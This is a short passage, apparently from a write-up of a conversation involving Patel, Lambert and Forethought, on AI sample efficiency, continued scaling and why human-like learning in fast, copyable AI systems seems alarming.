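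Forethought expects the opposite incentive during an explosion, when AI systems would have to master methods and jobs for which little data exists. Patel agreed with Lambert that companies should keep scaling what works, but he still thinks comparing AI with people helps identify what AI lacks. He also finds the prospect of success more alarming because current models are already so useful. A system that learned as efficiently as a person could also think faster, train on far more data and coordinate with its copies.
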